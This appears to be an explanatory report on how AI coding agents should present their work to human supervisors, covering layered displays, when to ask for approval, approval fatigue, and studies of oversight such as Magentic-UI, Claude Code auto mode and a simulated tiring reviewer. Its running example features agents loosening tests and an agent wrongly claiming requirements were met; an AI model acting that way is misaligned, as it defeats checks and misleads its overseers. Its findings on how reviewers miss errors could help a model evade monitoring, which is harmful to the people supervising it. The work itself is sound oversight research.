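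*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who saw a model's workings were also less able to detect and correct its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

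In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain, so an explanation can help them reject wrong advice if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who worked with a simulated AI system to find the way out of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often participants accepted wrong answers, and explanations made this less frequent in some conditions.

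Mazes suit this argument because a person can follow a marked path and see whether it reaches the exit. An explanation of an apartment price can't be checked this way, since the arithmetic may be correct even if the model ignores something important about the apartment. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Showing more of a model's workings gives people more to read, but it makes mistakes easier to find only in some tasks.

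The developer can estimate how much time a check is worth. Suppose the agents loosen a test once every ten hours, or once in every 3,000 actions, and each mistake costs $200. The expected loss is then under 7 cents per action. At $60 an hour, that pays for four seconds of the developer's time, even if the check catches every mistake. Reading a 40-word report takes ten seconds, so reading one for every action would cost more than it saves. But if only ten of the hour's 300 actions change a test, the developer can check only those and spend up to two minutes on each, which is long enough to open the file and compare the old and new time limits.

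## Choosing what to show

When the developer opens one of the ten test edits worth checking, the screen could show the two time limits, the agent's reason for the change, the files it read, its whole chain of thought or the test output. A designer has to decide which of these to show, in how much detail, and which to leave one click away. Designers call this last option layered detail, or progressive disclosure. Everyone sees a short first layer and can open fuller layers behind it.

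Layering can save a lot of reading. If each of the hour's 300 actions gets a ten-word line, the developer can read them all in 12.5 minutes, instead of 50 minutes for the 40-word reports. That leaves time to open about 20 actions for two minutes each. But the lines have to be specific enough for the developer to choose which 20 to open. If the agent raised the payment test's limit from 5 to 30 seconds, the line should give those numbers, because "Updated the payment test" gives the developer no reason to look further.

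### Telling more against reading less

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, turned part of this choice into a calculation. The information bottleneck is a method for replacing detailed information with a few labels while keeping whatever helps to predict some quantity of interest. Call the full detail X, the shortened version Z and the quantity the person needs to predict Y. The best shortened version is the one with the highest value of

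I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits about Y that the shortened version keeps. The second, complexity, is the number of bits it keeps about the original detail. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The number β sets how heavily complexity is penalised, so a higher β leads to coarser explanations.

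Suppose the agents make four kinds of edit equally often. Edits that loosen a test need correcting 80% of the time, edits to payment code need it 40% of the time, and edits to comments and edits to formatting never do. X is the kind of edit, and Y is whether it needs correcting. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. Overall, 30% of edits need correcting, so the developer starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Once the developer knows the kind of edit, 0.72 bits remain for a loosened test, 0.97 for payment code and none for the other two, an average of 0.42. Naming the kind of edit therefore provides 0.88 − 0.42 = 0.46 bits about Y.

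| What the developer sees | Complexity | Informativeness | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds by name | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| "Test", "payment code" or "other" | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.16 | −0.29 |
| "Test or payment code" or "other" | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling comments apart from formatting adds half a bit to the message and never helps, so four names always score lower than three labels. Of these options, three labels are best when attention has a low weight (β = 0.1), two when the weight is higher (0.2), and silence when it is very high (0.5).

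Sanneman and colleagues tested whether the two quantities correspond to what people experience. Participants received explanations, ranging from detailed to coarse, of an agent's reward function, the rule that scores how desirable each situation is for the agent. One task involved moving across a grid and the other collecting samples by colour. In both tasks, participants reported a heavier workload when the explanations were more complex, and had a poorer grasp of which features mattered when the explanations predicted the reward less accurately. A second measure of understanding, based on the behaviour the reward produces, followed the same pattern only in the grid task. The colour task needed more complicated pictures, and Sanneman and colleagues warn that a good abstraction still needs a clear display.

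These correlations come from tasks in which people only had to understand a reward function, so they are weak evidence about someone supervising five agents. The formula also gives every bit the same weight. If the agents loosen a test once in 3,000 actions, learning whether a given action did so provides about 0.004 bits on average, however expensive the mistake. A possible remedy is to measure the error in the predicted reward, as Sanneman and colleagues did in their experiments, instead of counting bits about it. If a designer measured that error in dollars, a missed $200 mistake would count as $200.

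### Telling only what the supervisor has wrong

The information bottleneck takes no account of what the developer already knows. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati (2017) made that their starting point in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their account, a system's plan puzzles a supervisor because the two have different pictures of the task. An explanation is a set of corrections to the supervisor's picture, and the best explanation is the shortest set after which the plan looks like the best one available:

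find the shortest E for which cost(plan, H + E) = lowest possible cost(H + E)

H is the supervisor's picture, and E is the set of corrections to it. The supervisor uses the corrected picture, H + E, to work out the costs.

Suppose an agent has to rename a field in 20 files. The developer expects it to edit them by hand, which takes ten minutes. A script in the project would do it in four, but the developer believes the script is broken and skips the payment files. The developer also doesn't know that the tests have moved to another folder. If the agent uses the script, it needs to say that the script works again and that it now covers the payment files. With only the first correction, the developer would still expect the agent to edit the payment files by hand. The agent doesn't have to mention that the tests moved, because that doesn't affect which plan is best.

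The agent could also avoid explaining by doing what the developer expects. In later work, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati let a system choose its plan and its explanation together, by minimising

length of E + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the system's cheapest plan)

The plan must still look best to the supervisor after the corrections. The costs in this formula are the real ones, according to the system's own picture, and α is the number of corrections worth reading to save one unit of cost. With cost in minutes, the example works out as follows:

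| Plan | Corrections needed | Agent's time | Total, α = 0.2 | Total, α = 0.4 | Total, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit every file by hand | 0 | 10 min | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Use the script, but edit the payment files by hand | 1 | 6 min | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Use the script for everything | 2 | 4 min | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A correction that takes the developer ten seconds to read costs 17 cents. If a minute of the agent's time costs 3 cents, α is 0.03 / 0.17, or about 0.18, and the agent should edit every file by hand. A drone with little battery left would have a much higher α, so it should fly the shorter route and explain it. But the calculation covers only one task. If the same job comes up every week, the agent should probably tell the developer once that the script works.

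A designer also has to know what the supervisor believes, and a system rarely has a reliable record of that. A more serious weakness is that the explanation counts as complete once the plan looks right to the supervisor, and the system's picture is assumed to be true. In the payment test, "The service needs about 12 seconds to answer here" might be enough to make the edit look sensible. If the service answered in one second last week, the edit is a bad idea, but the agent can't mention this because it never checked. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of explanation, in which no further correction from the system's picture would make the plan look wrong again. This prevents the explanation from leaving out inconvenient facts the system has, but it doesn't help when the system lacks the relevant facts.

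### What people found in an agent's trace

Neither formula shows whether people catch more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. Magentic-UI's trace shows the plan, a text entry for every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

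In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two people noticed that, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found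 the trace long, repetitive and hard to resume reading after doing something else.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a paragraph justifying the answer, with phrases the reader could click to see the matching screenshots. The specification summary was a checklist of what a correct answer required, plus a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would not bring guests. Participants judged finished tasks and could always open the full trace.

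| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried out one of them badly. With a checklist, the reader compares the result with the request instead.

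The comparison is weak, though, because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification tasks may have been easier. Participants took over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often. On average they liked the specification best and the full trace least, but the eight people who also ranked the displays for checking put the full trace first.

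In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this design and four with the plain trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Plain trace | New design | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
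|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is a difference divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. People recognised wrong answers 41 seconds faster, and those times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means less time. The intervals cover the values that fit the data, which range from a very large saving to a slight delay in recognising an error, and from a moderate loss to a large gain in accuracy. The study therefore cannot rule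 out that the design improved accuracy or that it reduced it.

Twelve people are enough to find common problems. If a display fault affects 30% of users, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 12 participants will run into it, but the chance falls to 46% if the fault affects 5%. Measuring a small effect takes many more people. By a standard calculation, a study that tests everyone with both designs would need roughly 240 people to detect an effect of 0.18 reliably. The result for confidence only just excludes zero and is one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating.

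The averages in the paper imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new design because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the plain trace. With the plain trace, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05). With the new design, their confidence was about the same in both cases (4.82 and 4.71), so a supervisor who rechecks whatever they feel unsure about would no longer be warned by low confidence.

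The ticks may be part of the problem. The researchers made the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Checking each requirement independently might have worked better.

### File names in Claude Code

Anthropic faced the same choice with Claude Code, which many developers use all day. Early in 2026, many of them objected when version 2.1.20 stopped listing the files its agent had read. According to Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism*, the screen now showed a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)" instead of the file names and the number of lines read.

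Boris Cherny gave Anthropic's reasons for the shorter display on the forum Hacker News. When the company released Claude Code, its agent could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later, it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days, so it produced far more output. Users told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed by it. A terminal window also has little room and only one size of text. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny said that most users preferred it, but he accepted that it had failed some of them.

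Developers in the same discussion wanted the file names so they could stop mistakes early. One had often noticed the agent reading the wrong files and interrupted it to add context, which saved thousands of tokens. At the prices given earlier, those tokens are worth only cents, so the time and the space saved in the conversation probably matter more. A chief technology officer explained that in a large business, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the system. He wanted to see what the agent read in its first few seconds, and once he knew it was in the right place, he moved on to other work.

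His habit takes little time. A developer who starts 30 tasks a day and looks at the file names for three seconds each time spends 90 seconds a day on it. Catching one misdirected search that would have wasted ten minutes saves more than six times that. The count takes less time to read but gives almost no information about whether the agent is in the right place. In information bottleneck terms, it has low complexity and close to zero informativeness.

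A developer who uses a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen, had a stronger objection. Sighted people can skim a long display, but this developer has to listen to every line in order. File names in the main display had been a usable compromise between a bare count and the full transcript. Layered detail depends on the user being able to open a layer and find something in it quickly, which not everyone can do.

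Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, which had shown everything. It now showed the file names but left out the agent's reasoning and some other output, and users now needed a keyboard shortcut to see the full transcript. Cherny argued that this was what people had asked for. Some developers still found the mode too wordy, lost their place when they switched views, or objected that a mode called "verbose" now hid things.

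A separate dispute concerned the agent's reasoning. Claude Code had been showing summaries of it, and Anthropic also stopped displaying these, which reduced delay. Cherny explained that most people did not look at them. He stressed that the change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned, and that users could turn the summaries back on. Anthropic's *Week 14* (2026), the product notes for 30 March to 3 April, lists the summaries as off by default in interactive sessions.

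Users gave practical reasons for wanting the reasoning back. Some stopped the agent when they saw it make a wrong assumption, and one often noticed while reading that their own request was missing an instruction. Others replied that the reasoning is an unreliable guide. One had seen the model write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so a supervisor who interrupted because of the reasoning would have stopped good work. The hint experiments described earlier support this caution, but they mainly show that reasoning can omit an influence, not that a visible wrong assumption is harmless.

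Cherny said that when the display of reasoning is off, session transcripts on the user's computer also omit it. A developer who wants to know a week later why an agent put off looking at the payment service would need to have turned the summaries on beforehand.

Claude Code has kept the layered approach. Anthropic's documentation says users can click a collapsed result to see the full output, and Anthropic's *interactive mode* describes a transcript viewer that opens with the same shortcut, Ctrl+O. Calls to outside services still collapse to a count, such as "Called slack 3 times", according to *code interactive mode*, a copy of the documentation. The settings page that Anthropic published in June 2026 still includes verbose mode, along with a one-line recap for users who return after a few minutes and a screen-reader display without borders or animations. The screen-reader display makes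 the text easier to listen to, but the page does not say that it gives users the middle level of detail the developer had asked for.

Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions that the user can later approve. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has let users approve an action from this list only if they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window that is too short.

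### What belongs in the first layer

Under both formulas, the facts most worth showing are those that would change the supervisor's decision. A designer can estimate a fact's value by multiplying the chance that it changes the decision by the gain when it does, then compare that value with the cost of reading the fact. The words "did not open the payment code" take about 1.5 seconds to read, or 2.5 cents of the developer's time. If they lead the developer to stop one $200 mistake in every hundred edits to tests, they are worth an average of $2 per edit. The number of tests the agent ran would seldom change the developer's decision.

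A first layer for the payment test could therefore read: "Raised the payment test's limit from 5 to 30 seconds. Assumed a slow service is normal; did not open the payment code." That is 22 words, little more than half the length of the original report. The reasoning behind this rule is sound, but there is little direct evidence that it helps people catch errors. That evidence is mainly the specification summary's better results, on tasks that may have been easier, and complaints about file names from a self-selected group of developers.

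The evidence for stating assumptions is better. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier, people rejected more wrong advice when the display showed what the agent was unsure of. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. However, the final design also listed assumptions, and people missed as many wrong answers as before. An agent can only list the assumptions it recognises, and a short list may lead people to think there are no others.

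A study of 12 people suggests that linking each claim to its evidence saves time, but it may not help people judge the evidence better. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence, and one pointed out that such links let people check only the path the agent had taken. For the payment test, a link to the successful test run would confirm that the test passed but give no information about the service. A link to last week's response times would be more useful, but to provide it, the agent would have to look for evidence against its own edit.

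Keeping the details retrievable is the easiest rule to defend, because it adds little burden and every summary leaves something out. All 12 participants in the final Magentic-UI study used the text trace at some point, even with the specification in front of them. Other coding agents also keep the details available. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* describes a compact display with a shortcut to the full output, and Dreadnode advises users to expand the display when something goes wrong. Designers agree on this approach, but none of these sources measured whether people open the hidden detail when they need it.

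Retrievable detail also has to last until someone asks for it. According to Anthropic's settings page, Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days unless the user chooses another period. The complaints in the payment example began after about the same length of time.

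## Choosing when to speak, ask or stay silent

The timing of the 22-word report on the payment test affects what the developer can do with it. If the agent sends the report before making the edit and waits, the developer can refuse. If the report arrives an hour after the edit, other agents may already have built on the change.

| When the report comes | What the developer can still prevent | What it delays |
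|---|---|---|
| Before the action, with the agent waiting | The action and all its effects | The agent, until the developer answers |
| Before the action, without waiting | The action, if the developer reacts in time | The agent, for about a second of writing |
| During the action | The remaining steps | Almost nothing |
| After the action | Later work that depends on it, and any effects the developer can reverse | The discovery of a mistake |
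| On request | Whatever is still open when the developer asks | The discovery of a mistake, perhaps for good |

A late report is often good enough because the developer can undo most of what a coding agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the five agents would take two or three irreversible actions an hour, and the developer could easily approve each one beforehand. However, a language model classified the actions, and a reversible action can have irreversible effects. For example, restoring the payment test's time limit takes seconds but doesn't undo a month of slow payments.

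A car that has to brake for an obstacle has no time to report first, so it should brake and then explain. The explanation may stop a puzzled driver from pressing the accelerator. The car can start a two-second announcement five seconds before a planned lane change, which leaves the driver three seconds to check the mirror and cancel.

Output produced on request, such as a model's replies to OpenAI's follow-up questions, takes no effort until someone asks for it, but it helps only a supervisor who already has a doubt.

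### The value of a question

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used decision theory to choose between acting, asking and waiting. Its example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

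If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected value of opening it is

*p* × value if wanted + (1 − *p*) × value if unwanted

The expected value of waiting has the same form. Suppose the right choice is worth 1, opening an unwanted calendar is worth 0.6, and failing to open a wanted one is worth 0.4. Opening it is then worth 0.6 + 0.4*p* and waiting is worth 1 − 0.6*p*, so they are equal when *p* is 40%. Asking leads to the right choice but annoys the user slightly, so it might be worth 0.9 whatever the user wants. With these invented values, LookOut should wait when *p* is below about 17%, open the calendar when it is above 75%, and ask in between.

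LookOut's user knows whether they want the calendar. A supervisor may not know whether an action is wrong, so a question to a supervisor has a further source of uncertainty. Let *p* now be the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the supervisor catches it if it is, *L* the loss averted by catching it, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

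*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

For an action with a 1% chance of being wrong, a possible loss of $500 and a question that costs $1, or a minute of the developer's time, the result depends on *d*:

| Chance of catching a wrong action | Value of asking | Value minus the $1 cost | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.00 | $3.00 | $125 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $0 | $500 |
| 10% | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $1,000 |

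Asking takes up the developer's reading time, and it may also leave the agent idle or lead the developer to refuse a sound action. If the developer rejects 15% of correct edits and each rejection wastes $2, as in the earlier example, these rejections add about 30 cents to the average cost of a question.

After an interruption, the developer also needs time to return to other work. If that takes a minute and each answer takes 20 seconds, six questions take eight minutes when asked separately and three when asked together. Horvitz recommended weighing the benefit of acting now against the benefit of waiting for a less distracting moment. An agent can save up its questions about reversible edits and keep working, but it has to ask about an email to a customer before sending it.

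A designer also has to decide what the system should do when nobody answers. LookOut withdrew its question after a while, and waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. A coding agent could treat silence as permission to rename a variable, but it should wait for explicit approval before deleting a database.

### How asking lowers the chance of catching an error

The rule treats *d* as fixed, but asking questions can reduce it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

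Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

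In the $500 example, a question is worth 85 cents when *d* is 17% and 25 cents when it is 5%, so neither covers a cost of $1. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful on a real project. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was preparing to replace most prompts with an automated check. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he is giving an opinion rather than a second measurement.

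The rule is misleading when a designer applies it to one prompt at a time, because it then leaves out the effect on later questions. A careless two-second click costs the developer about 3 cents, and even when *d* is 5%, the question is worth 25 cents, so asking seems worthwhile. But if *d* falls by 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by about 0.24 points. A prompt with 40 others still to come therefore reduces their combined value by 40 × 1% × 0.24% × $500, or 48 cents. This brings the cost of the question to 51 cents, which is more than it is worth.

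Asking fewer questions can therefore catch more errors, if the agents ask about the actions most likely to be wrong. Suppose four of an hour's 300 actions are wrong, and three of those four are among 30 that look risky. If the agents ask only about the 30, and the developer catches 17% of the wrong ones, the developer catches 0.51 errors an hour on average. If the agents ask about all 300, and *d* is 17% for the first 50 and 5% for the rest, *d* averages 7% and the developer catches 0.28 errors an hour.

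The advantage depends on how well the agents pick out the risky actions. If they chose 30 at random, those would contain 0.4 wrong actions on average, and the developer would catch only 0.07 errors an hour. Asking about everything would then be better, even with a tired developer.

One question about a plan can cover many actions. If each of 20 actions independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is. A three-minute review that caught 30% of such cases would be worth $27 and cost $3. But a plan shows only what the agent intends to do. The third agent may have decided to raise the time limit only after it saw the test fail, in which case the change would not have been in any plan.

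### How people approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This could be a sign of fatigue, but a perfect reviewer would also approve at least 97% if no more than 3% of the actions were wrong. The planted commands are better evidence because every approval of one was a mistake.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they evidently read some requests. A plan may give them more to object to than a single command does. This rate isn't evidence that users catch more errors in plans, since they can reject a workable plan because they want something else.

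Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for allowing shell commands. Some rules permit any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. Adding a prompt may therefore lead users to turn off several others.

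As users gain experience, they move from being in the loop, where they approve actions beforehand, towards being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and can interrupt it. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn, which runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

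Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but part of the increase arises because users who stop approving each action in advance can no longer refuse a bad one and have to interrupt instead. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up. Not every interruption catches an error, either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

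The agent can also decide when to stop. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A choice may hold the supervisor's attention better than a request to confirm, because it gives them something to decide. But Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and a model labelled the reasons for stopping, so the percentages may be inaccurate.

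These figures predate a change to the product. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check allows or blocks actions, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

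*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who receives too many requests from a guard, a program that decides which actions need a person's approval. The study used 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard let actions below a chosen score proceed and sent the rest to the reviewer.

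The reviewer in the simulation is a formula. After a number of reviews *n*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − capacity)

Up to the capacity, the reviewer catches everything. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th review, 40% at the 55th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the guard's threshold to find the share of escalations that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

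| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass when all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions gives the reviewer 80 to check instead of 125. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions pass, compared with about 47 when the guard escalates everything. The guard itself lets some through when it escalates only 64%, but the reviewer is less tired when the others arrive.

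Ignoring reviewer fatigue leads to the opposite recommendation. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should have been blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never tires, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty, because the guard is poor at telling these difficult actions apart.

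Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve without measuring it in people, and acknowledges that full escalation does worse because of that assumption. If the reviewer caught 14% of dangerous actions regardless of how many came before, each extra escalation could only help detection, though it would still take up time. The formula also ignores rest, so a reviewer who takes an hour off returns just as tired.

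The simulation assumes a much better reviewer than the people in Anthropic's test. Its reviewer catches everything when fresh and 20% when exhausted, which is still more than the 17% that testers caught early in their sessions. The testers had not been told to look for dangerous commands, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference shows how uncertain the real curve is.

The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. An action that one company considers dangerous could therefore be routine at another.

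The best share of 64% applies only to this set of actions, two thirds of which were dangerous. At that rate, the developer's five agents would produce 192 questions an hour, nearly all about sound actions. The more useful result is that a designer should test the guard and the reviewer together. Turan describes oversight as allocating a limited amount of attention, and Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, likewise lists attention allocation as the central concern in overseeing agents.

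### Adjusting output to trust and workload

If a supervisor's attention varies, a system could show more or less information depending on their condition. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, built for a simulated search of buildings, half of which contained gunmen. A robot looked into each building and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. Searching took participants 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds.

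At low transparency, participants saw the robot's finding and its recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had measured. High transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always took 7 seconds. Without the images, participants would have done best to ignore the robot and wear heavy armour every time.

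Akash and colleagues modelled each participant as having high or low trust and high or low workload. The system could not observe these states directly, so it estimated trust from whether the person followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to answer. The model also included the current recommendation, whether the previous one had been right, and the level of transparency. The researchers fitted it to data from 196 people recruited online, each of whom searched 15 buildings at every level of transparency.

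A control program then chose the transparency for each building, balancing good decisions against quick answers with a weight that the designer could set. When both had equal weight, the program never showed the images, because they took too long to read. When decisions had 95% of the weight, it showed the images if the person was very likely to be in the high-trust state, which gave more evidence to people who seemed ready to agree with anything.

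The researchers tested three such programs on another 197 people. Showing the images every time produced the best decisions but slow answers. The adaptive programs fell between constant high and constant low transparency in both decision quality and speed. A program that gave decision quality 91% of the weight produced better decisions than constant medium transparency, but slower answers. The programs thus let a designer choose how to balance speed and accuracy, but did not remove the conflict between them.

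Estimating trust this way is difficult because the evidence is ambiguous. In the fitted model, people with high trust agreed 98% of the time and people with low trust disagreed more than 99% of the time, so the trust estimate depended almost entirely on the person's last answer. If the system starts with an 87% estimate of high trust, a single disagreement lowers it to about 13%, before any allowance for changes between buildings. But the person might have disagreed because they noticed that one recommendation was wrong, which is calibrated reliance, not a loss of trust.

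Response time has the same problem. The model treats answers under about 1.2 seconds as more typical of low workload, and slower ones as more typical of high workload. But a slow answer can also come from someone who is thinking carefully or answering the phone. The researchers removed 25 people from the first study because their very slow responses suggested they weren't paying attention. If the developer approves a request in under two seconds, the decision could have been easy, or they could have approved it without reading it.

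Akash and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. They treated trust and workload as independent, although one may affect the other. They also fitted the model to missions in which the display stayed the same, but their programs sometimes changed it from one building to the next. Changing the display may increase workload, since the person has to find their place again.

A system could measure *d* more directly by planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did. If the developer catches about 14% of them, the system would need around 46 prompts to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. The test would use up some of the attention it was meant to measure, and the developer's condition could change before it ended.

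### Four tones from Deep Space 1

A system can also report very little for long periods. NASA tried this with Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Spacecraft usually send engineers regular telemetry (measurements such as temperatures and voltages). Receiving it takes hours on the large antennas of the Deep Space Network, which many missions share. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues write in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations* that the experiment was meant to reduce both the number of transmissions and the amount of routine data ground staff had to analyse.

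With the new method, onboard software assessed the spacecraft's condition and chose one of four radio tones. Small antennas and cheap receivers can detect these tones, according to *Beacon Monitor Operations*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The definitions in the first two columns come from JPL's report on the test, *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues. The third column applies these definitions to a coding agent.

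| Tone | Meaning for the spacecraft | Possible meaning for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working; no telemetry needed | Work is going to plan |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent; make contact when convenient | A test's time limit has changed |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the condition may get worse | The agent will run out of disk space this afternoon |
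| Urgent | A critical part has failed; make contact at once | The agent has deleted customer data |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna is not facing Earth, or a fault has prevented the signal | The agent has crashed or lost its connection |

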